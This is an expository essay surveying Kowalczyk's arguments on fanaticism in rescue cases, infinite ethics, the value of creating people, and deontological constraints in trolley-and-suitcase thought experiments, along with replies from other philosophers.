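Like the case of Ann and Bob, the argument combines concern for each person's prospects with indifference to who gets what. These ideas conflicted in that case because Ann and Bob were risk-averse when trading the size of a benefit against its probability. In this argument, each person only compares a larger chance of survival with a smaller one, and any sane attitude to risk favours the larger chance.

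Pettigrew's caution is different because it applies to the total. If we apply r(p) = p² to the number of people saved, the small island scores 1 and the large island 4 × (1/3)², or about 0.44. Under this rule, the boat goes to the small island even in the opaque version, where all five people would have a better chance if it went to the large one. Anyone who accepts the Greater-Chance Principle must therefore reject this rule, at least for rescues.

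Some other risk-averse views are compatible with all four premises. Kowalczyk describes one that first compares the worst welfare level anyone might end up with under each option. If these are tied, it favours the option with fewer people expected at that level, and then moves on to the next-worst level. In the volcano case someone may die either way, so the view compares expected deaths, which are 4 for the small island and about 3.67 for the large one. Yet when only one person is affected, the same view would give up any amount of expected welfare for the slightest improvement in the worst case. It also never lets benefits to better-off people outweigh a loss to someone worse off, so the argument does not depend on utilitarianism.

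The premises also allow individuals to ignore tiny probabilities when weighing them against sure benefits, as long as they still prefer a greater chance of survival to a smaller one. But the premises do not allow the captain to ignore a tiny chance of reaching the large island. Kowalczyk thinks it would be implausible to ignore that chance when no individual could plausibly ignore it. If the chance is imprecise, the argument still works unless the reasonable estimates come arbitrarily close to zero. The argument is about which option is better, and he accepts that a version about what we ought to do would be less compelling.

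Many people will still be uneasy, which Kowalczyk attributes partly to our limited ability to estimate probabilities. Suppose a reliable expert tells you that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. On average it would save 1.25 lives, which is better than saving one for certain. But if the expert's figure has a margin of error of just 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true average could be between 0.25 and 2.25. You should then be quite unsure whether to donate, even if fanaticism is true.

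This explains doubts about close cases. But with ten times as many lives at stake, the same margin would give an average between 2.5 and 22.5, and the donation would be better anywhere in that range. People who would remain uneasy no matter how many lives we added must have some other reason, unless their margin of error includes zero.

### Infinitely many people

The four premises contradict each other if there may be infinitely many people. Kowalczyk imagines an endless row of people in danger and two plans for helping them:

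| Probability | Front plan saves | Back plan saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Person 1 | Person 2 |
| 2/9 | Persons 1–2 | Persons 3–4 |
| 4/27 | Persons 1–4 | Persons 5–8 |
| and so on | | |

Person 1 is certain to survive under the front plan and certain to die under the back plan, and everyone else is twice as likely to survive under the front plan. The front plan is therefore better by the Greater-Chance Principle. But both plans save the same number of people in every state of the world, so they are equally good by Impartiality and Statewise Indifference.

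Other arguments for fanaticism face similar problems. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examined one by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. It relies on the idea that events in a distant galaxy that we cannot affect should not change how we rank our options here. Russell showed that this idea conflicts with the almost undisputed principle that one option is better than another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

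His proof uses a lottery W, in which we toss a coin until it lands heads and create 2 happy lives if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each possible outcome has one life fewer, so W is better than either. If another coin lands heads, X produces one life and Y produces one fewer than twice W's result. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y together therefore always produce as many lives as two copies of W. Yet if we could rank what happens here and in the distant galaxy separately, two copies of W would have to be better than X and Y together.

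The arguments for fanaticism would still work if we restricted such principles to finite cases. But Russell thinks the need for restrictions may be a sign that something is wrong with the underlying ideas. The intuition about distant galaxies, for instance, does not depend on whether a lottery has finitely many outcomes. He does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

Kowalczyk replies that our concept of "better" may be indeterminate in infinite cases. He compares this to Galileo's puzzle about whether there are fewer square numbers than whole numbers. The squares are only some of the whole numbers, which suggests that there are fewer, but we can pair the two sets one to one, which suggests that there are equally many. These tests always give the same answer for finite collections. On one recent account, there is no fact about which test to give up for infinite ones, because our ordinary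 concept of number can be extended either way. Similarly, we could extend "better" by adding up each person's expected gain, which favours the front plan, or by working out the expected total gain, which makes the plans equal. Fanaticism about rescues is true on both extensions, so we need not choose.

He has some sympathy for the worry that this would make many disputes in infinite ethics merely verbal, and replies that disputes involving finitely many possible people would not be. But the contradiction can arise even if the actual population is sure to be finite, as long as infinitely many possible people have some chance of existing. That could well be true of a future with no fixed end, so the reply works better for the volcano case than for conclusions about human extinction.

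### The case for ignoring tiny chances

Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, thinks that fanaticism is so counterintuitive that only very strong arguments could justify it, and he finds no such arguments. His main example is a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and funding research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research would produce a billion happy lives on average but would almost certainly achieve nothing. He also points out that, on modest further assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good, and so should in practice spend all their effort pursuing such chances.

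Barrett favours ignoring tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference. The standard objection is that any cut-off would be arbitrary. A 99% chance of 10 lives seems better than one life for certain, a 98% chance of 100 lives seems better still, and roughly 6,000 such steps lead to a chance of about 10⁻²⁷ of an astronomical number of lives. Barrett replies that the line between negligible and other probabilities is vague, like the line between a heap of sand and a few grains, so there can be a line even though no single step seems to cross it.

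Fanatics also make bad sequences of choices. They value a lottery like W above any result it could have, since each result is finite. Suppose a fanatic owns a ticket for W and pays a little to exchange it for a ticket in a separate, slightly better lottery. Once they learn the new ticket's result, whatever it is, they will pay any finite price to get the old ticket back. People who ignore small probabilities can also pay for exchanges that leave them where they started, but Barrett considers the fanatic's losses worse because they have no limit.

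He does not discuss Kowalczyk's argument, which is harder for him to answer than the one about gradual steps. With his own numbers, the volcano case has 1,000 people on the small island, 10²⁷ on the large one and a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of reaching the large one. In the opaque version, each person's chance of survival is about 10⁻²⁴ if the boat goes to the small island and 10⁻¹⁸ if it goes to the large one. Someone who ignores the chance of reaching the large island must deny that it is better to give every person a million times the chance of survival. They could answer that everyone is almost certain to die in either case, while a trip to the small island is sure to save 1,000 people. It is reasonable to care about that, but it means rejecting the Greater-Chance Principle.

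In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) holds that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and excludes only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. He also argues that, in real circumstances, any view that satisfies a minimal principle of rationality must very often rank options by expected value, though some freedom remains in sufficiently extreme cases. If so, risk aversion and ignoring small probabilities may both make less practical difference than they seem to, although human extinction could still be one of the extreme cases.

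Kowalczyk's argument does not establish Bostrom's suggestion about extinction, because it is about rescuing people, not creating them. Everyone on the two islands already exists and will die without help, so we can ask what chance of survival each has. But nearly all of the 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's sum belong to people whom extinction would prevent from existing rather than kill. Kowalczyk thinks that if his argument succeeds, the problem can only lie with the goods to which we apply fanaticism, not with fanaticism itself. A tiny reduction in the risk of extinction may then outweigh saving a million lives today, but only if creating a happy person is a good of the right kind.

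## Creating people and acting in everyone's interest

Whether creating a happy person is that kind of good depends partly on how much personal identity matters, the theme of Kowalczyk's doctoral thesis. The thesis introduces this theme with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Doctors can save a premature baby, but the cost will lower her sibling's standard of living. In a second case there is no baby yet, and the parents can have one a little later, which will lower the sibling's standard of living by the same amount. The only difference is that in the first case the baby has already been alive for a very short time. Many people think this difference is decisive, and would think so however short the time was.

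Kowalczyk doubts that personal identity can matter morally. Following Derek Parfit, he considers imaginary cases of fission, in which one person divides into two, each of whom remembers the original's life. He argues that, on almost any account of personal identity, whether an earlier and a later stage of life belong to the same person can then depend on something outside both of them, such as whether the other half survived. He thinks nothing that matters morally should depend on that. He admits that, although this argument would stop us caring how moments of life are grouped into persons, we could still care about the average quality of those moments or about equality between them.

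### Zeno's shrinking life

In *Transfinitely Transitive Value* (2021), Kowalczyk reaches a conclusion about creating people without relying on fission. He starts with a constantly neutral life, which is equally good for the person living it however long it lasts. Suppose we add a person, Zeno, who has such a life lasting 80 years, and then keep halving its length without affecting anyone else. The table also covers a constantly good life, which is better the longer it lasts, and a constantly bad one, which is worse.

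| Zeno's life | If constantly neutral | If constantly good | If constantly bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | – | – | – |
| 40 years | As good as 80 years | Worse than 80 years | Better than 80 years |
| 20 years | As good as 40 years | Worse than 40 years | Better than 40 years |
| and so on | | | |
| Never exists | As good as 80 years | Worse than 80 years | Better than 80 years |

The last row is Kowalczyk's conclusion. For the neutral life, he derives it in three steps:

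1. Each outcome is as good as the next, because the same people exist in both and everyone is equally well off.
2. The outcomes converge on the one in which Zeno never exists. After enough halvings, they differ from it for only a fraction of a second.
3. If a sequence of outcomes converges on a limit, and each outcome is as good as the next, then the first is as good as the limit.

The third step is an infinite form of transitivity. Ordinary transitivity lets us compare the first outcome with any later outcome in the sequence, but not with the limit. Kowalczyk points out that numbers have the infinite property too, since the limit of a sequence that never rises cannot be greater than its first member. He argues separately for the good and bad lives because philosophers who accept transitivity for "better than" have often doubted it for "equally good".

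Real lives have ups and downs, but we can compare any life with a constantly neutral one. If the life is better for the person than the neutral one, adding it makes the outcome better.

Two well-known theories conflict with this, if we count a life as worth living exactly when it is better than a constantly neutral one. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average welfare. If one person exists at −10, adding another at −2 raises the average to −6, so on this theory, creating someone with a bad life makes the outcome better. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding the results together. If that amount is 5, adding a life worth 3 makes the outcome worse, even though the life is good. If we also accept that outcomes with equally many people are better when their total welfare is higher, Kowalczyk's argument leads to total utilitarianism,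 the theory of value that Pettigrew assumes.

It also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any large population with excellent lives, a much larger one whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Adding 999,000 constantly neutral lives to a population of 1,000 people with a welfare of 100 each lowers average welfare to 0.1, but by Kowalczyk's argument the outcome is exactly as good as before. It would be better still if each of the million people had a welfare of 0.11, since total welfare, average welfare and equality would all be higher. Anyone who finds this conclusion unacceptable has a reason to look again at the three steps.

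### Do shorter lives approach non-existence?

The second step is the most doubtful. Someone could object that an outcome with Zeno stays a fixed distance from one without him, because the two contain different numbers of people. Kowalczyk thinks it implausible to treat the number of people as a separate dimension of closeness, on top of the physical differences between outcomes. He also offers a simple model in which each life is a point whose coordinates are its length and welfare, and non-existence is at the origin. A life of 40 years with a welfare of 30 is then √(40² + 30²) = 50 units from non-existence. If a neutral life has a welfare of zero, Zeno's shrinking life approaches the origin.

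But we could instead add one unit of distance whenever somebody exists in only one of the two outcomes, and the measure would still be consistent. So the model shows that Kowalczyk's notion of closeness is coherent, but not that it is the right one. People who think Broome's two cases differ greatly will probably prefer the measure with the added unit.

The argument also assumes that lives can be as short as we like. In reply to the objection that time may have a smallest unit, Kowalczyk notes that physics routinely treats time as continuous. The objection that a life must have some minimum length is harder to dismiss. If a life must last at least a day, ever shorter lives approach a one-day life, and we learn nothing about non-existence. If it must last more than a day, ever shorter lives approach a length of exactly a day, which is too short to be a life, and the argument works as before.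 Kowalczyk finds the second reading slightly more natural, but it would be strange if the value of creating people depended on which reading is correct.

### The person-affecting reply

On person-affecting views, the moral weight of a person's welfare depends on whether that person already exists or will exist anyway. Elliott Thornley, a critic of these views, explains their appeal in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*. Many such views start from the claims that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for somebody, and that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. Kowalczyk's argument is compatible with the second claim, because its conclusion is that the world is better with a happy Zeno in it, not that existence is better for Zeno. But anyone who accepts both claims must reject that conclusion.

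Thornley illustrates the stakes with a $4,500 donation that could either save a child from malaria or very slightly raise humanity's chance of surviving the century. As in Bostrom's comparison, the second use does more good on average if the future would contain enough good lives. Defenders of person-affecting views can reply that those future lives do not count in the same way as the child's, even if Kowalczyk is right about rescues.

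Ignoring possible people would be implausible, because we should surely accept a small loss to prevent the creation of many people with awful lives. Many philosophers therefore defend an asymmetry, on which we have reason not to create bad lives but no requirement to create good ones. Teruji Thomas, one of Kowalczyk's two thesis supervisors, developed four such views in 2023. "Hard" versions forbid us to harm other people to create happy ones, while "soft" versions permit it if the new lives are good enough. "Narrow" versions let us create either a person with a welfare of 100 or a different person with a welfare of 1. "Wide" versions avoid this awkward verdict about non-identity by treating the two as counterparts and requiring us to create the happier one. If the present generation could secure a long, happy future by making its own lives barely worth living, hard views would forbid the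 sacrifice and soft views would at most permit it.

Kowalczyk defends a weaker asymmetry, that we have more reason not to create bad lives than to create good ones. To see why, suppose we were permitted to create Zeno with a constantly bad life. Someone offers you a free choice between no Zeno and Zeno with a bad life of 80 years, 40 years, 20 years and so on. Whichever you pick, you can then pay a small amount to switch to the next option. From "no Zeno", you are permitted by assumption to pay to create him, and from any other option you should pay to halve the length of his bad life. So whatever you pick, you may end up paying for something you could have had for free. Permission not to create a happy Zeno does not lead to this trap, because you can leave him uncreated. Kowalczyk has not proved that no other trap exists, though he thinks there is none. He also still holds that failing to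 create a happy person makes the outcome worse.

Defenders of person-affecting views can say that creating a happy person and creating nobody are incomparable. They cannot say that the two are exactly equally good, because then creating someone with a life worth 50 would be just as good as creating the same person with a life worth 100, and the second is better for that person. Kowalczyk concedes in a note that views that treat the two options as incomparable avoid the most worrying problems of average utilitarianism. These views violate the infinite form of transitivity, but they do not rank outcomes in a circle. Someone who is more confident in the asymmetry than in a principle about infinite sequences gives up fairly little by accepting such a view.

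Thornley's own objection may be more troubling for person-affecting views. He argues that in cases of fission these views either face problems much like those of total utilitarianism or turn out not to be very person-affecting. He also has some sympathy for a shorter argument, close to the theme of Kowalczyk's thesis. On these views, our obligations can depend on who is identical to whom, but they cannot do so if questions of identity have no answers except ones we stipulate.

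### One suitcase on the footbridge

Personal identity could still affect what is permissible, even if it makes no difference to how good an outcome is. We may impose a hardship on a child for that child's own later benefit, but many people think it wrong to do so for a sibling's. Deontologists accept constraints of this kind, which forbid harming some people to help others even when the result would be better.

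In *People in Suitcases* (2022), Kowalczyk tests these constraints with a case that, like the volcano rescue, has an opaque version. A, B and C are each inside a suitcase, and nobody knows who is in which. A runaway trolley is heading for two of the suitcases, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. You can push a lever that drops the third suitcase in front of the trolley, which would kill the person inside and save the other two. This would cut each person's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3.

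| View | Nobody knows who is where | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| Permissivism (no constraints) | Push | Push |
| Ex ante deontology | Push | Do not push |
| Ex post deontology | Do not push | Do not push |

Ex ante deontology looks like an attractive compromise. Robert Nozick defended constraints by arguing that the person we sacrifice gets nothing in return that outweighs the loss. When nobody knows who is where, pushing improves everyone's prospects, so his argument no longer seems to apply.

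Ex ante deontology runs into trouble when there is more than one decision to make. Suppose the lever is rusty, so you must start pushing at 12:00 and keep going until the trolley arrives at 13:15. At 13:00 everyone will peek out of their suitcases. If you stop then, the person on the footbridge will be mildly traumatised by the narrow escape. At 12:00 pushing is in everyone's interest, so ex ante deontology requires you to start. At 13:00 you can see whom you would kill, so it requires you to stop. Two people then die and the third is traumatised. If you had walked away at 12:00, the same two would have died without the third being traumatised.

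A "sophisticated" ex ante deontologist predicts this change of mind and never starts. But suppose the lever works instantly, and you can push it at noon, or wait until 13:00, when you will have seen who is where. Pushing at noon would traumatise the two survivors, who would hear the victim's screams for an hour. The best plan for everyone is to wait and push at 13:00, but you know that you would then refuse. You therefore push at noon, traumatising two people only to avoid choosing with more information. In the thesis, Kowalczyk adds that such a deontologist who already knew who was where would have reason to take a pill to forget.

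A "resolute" ex ante deontologist avoids both results by sticking to the plan that was in everyone's interest at the start. Judith Jarvis Thomson held a view of this kind in 1990. However, it makes the permissibility of killing depend on the past in odd ways. If in 1990 you foresaw that you would face this choice in 2020, with everyone visible, whether you may push would depend on whether you also foresaw who would be in which suitcase. Ordinary intuitions about killing would also become unreliable, since some forgotten moment might have made a killing permissible.

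Kowalczyk finds similar faults in two other compromises. Caspar Hare thinks you must push when nobody knows who is where and may push when everyone knows. Kieran Setiya thinks you may push when nobody knows and must not when everyone does. In the case of the rusty lever, both views allow you to start at noon and stop an hour later.

### Why Kowalczyk rejects constraints

Ex post deontology survives these cases, because it never allows you to push. Kowalczyk argues against it by adapting a case of Hare's. A second track has its own trolley and three suitcases full of sand in the same positions. You can move A's suitcase to the corresponding place on the second track, or A's and B's, or all three. If you move any of them, the suitcase on the second footbridge will drop and stop the second trolley.

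Moving A cuts A's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects nobody else. Moving B and then C does the same for each of them. But once you have moved all three, you have dropped one person to save two, as in the original case. An ex post deontologist could stop after moving A, because moving B creates a 2/3 chance that one person's death will save another. Kowalczyk objects that this would mean caring more about causal structure than about people, since moving B affects only B, who would want to be moved.

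Kowalczyk thinks deontologists cannot always do what is better for someone and worse for nobody, even when there is no uncertainty. In another case from the thesis, everyone can see who is where, and you decide both who will be on the footbridge and whether to drop the suitcase.

| On the footbridge | If you leave the suitcase | If you drop it |
|---|---|---|
| A | B and C die | A dies |
| B | A and C die | B dies |
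| C | A and B die | C dies |

Suppose you leave A on the footbridge. C can ask you to put B there and drop the suitcase, since A will live and B will die either way. The constraint then requires you to leave B on the footbridge rather than use B to save the others. But then A can ask you to put C there and drop the suitcase, for the same reason. If you continue in this way, you return to leaving A on the footbridge, and there is an objection to every option.

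The thesis also contains a more general argument. Suppose that a coin toss will determine which of two people you could harm to benefit the other, and that both would want an even chance of the benefit or the harm. Planning to go ahead however the coin lands is then in both people's interest. Kowalczyk assumes that you should carry out such a plan, and that it makes no difference whether anyone was ever ignorant of who would lose. Together, these assumptions imply that you should harm one person to benefit the other even if there was never a coin toss. How large the benefit must be depends on how much risk aversion is rational. Like the social-contract argument that Weithman criticised, this one connects risk with distribution, but it starts from ignorance that people could really have.

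Kowalczyk concludes that consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, respects individual people better than deontology does. Strictly, his arguments support only permissivism, which still allows moral options (permissions to do less than the best). Two 2024 articles, both with abstracts on PhilArchive, examine other parts of commonsense morality. In *Opaque Options*, Kowalczyk and Aidan B. Penn imagine that you need a dose of medicine to save your leg, while a stranger on another island needs it to save their life. Moral options seem to let you redirect the only ship to the farther island, whether you or the stranger is there. But when fog hides who is on which island, redirecting the ship gives both of you a worse prospect because it delays the ship.

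*A New Puzzle for Limited Aggregation* discusses limited aggregation, the view that many smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one only if they are close enough to it in size. On this view, enough lost legs might outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. Unlike other recent puzzles for the view, Kowalczyk's does not involve rational aversion to risk.

### The best answer for deontologists

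*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, brought the suitcases to a wider audience. It adds a medical case in which nine of ten patients in comas have a fatal disease, nobody knows which nine, and a medicine would cure those nine but kill the tenth. The doctor should surely treat all ten, and the post challenges ex post deontologists to explain how this differs from pushing. They can answer that the tenth patient's death does nothing to save the others, whereas the trolley stops only because it hits someone.

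Some commenters defended deontology as a way of keeping commitments and earning trust. The post's author replied that this is a form of consequentialism, since it recommends rules for their good effects. Others objected that nobody faces such choices with such exact knowledge. Their objection is a reason not to base everyday rules on these cases, but it does not remove a conflict between principles.

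A better reply denies that pushing improves everyone's prospects. One commenter pointed out that pushing does not help the person in the suitcase on the footbridge. The philosopher Anna Mahtani had already raised a similar puzzle, which Kowalczyk discusses in a note. If we refer to people by name, each has a 1/3 chance of dying if you push. But "the person on the footbridge" is certain to die if you push and certain to live if you don't. Kowalczyk expects logicians' work on similar puzzles to supply a solution, and adds that he could use a version of the case with objective chances. In that version, the suitcases presumably would not have been shuffled yet. In the original they have been, so the person on the footbridge has no objective chance of being anywhere else.

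A deontologist can therefore say that whoever is on the footbridge has a complaint, which counts even if we don't know who they are. Another comment states a principle that fits this answer, that you may sacrifice yourself but no one else without their consent. The deontologist's view has its worst result in the case with two tracks. Once A has moved, the deontologist must refuse to move B, although moving B would halve B's risk of death and leave everyone else's unchanged. A reader of the newsletter version of the post wasn't troubled by such results, because deontologists already accept that constraints can leave people worse off in expectation. But constraints usually protect one person from being sacrificed for others, and here B is the only person whose prospects would change.
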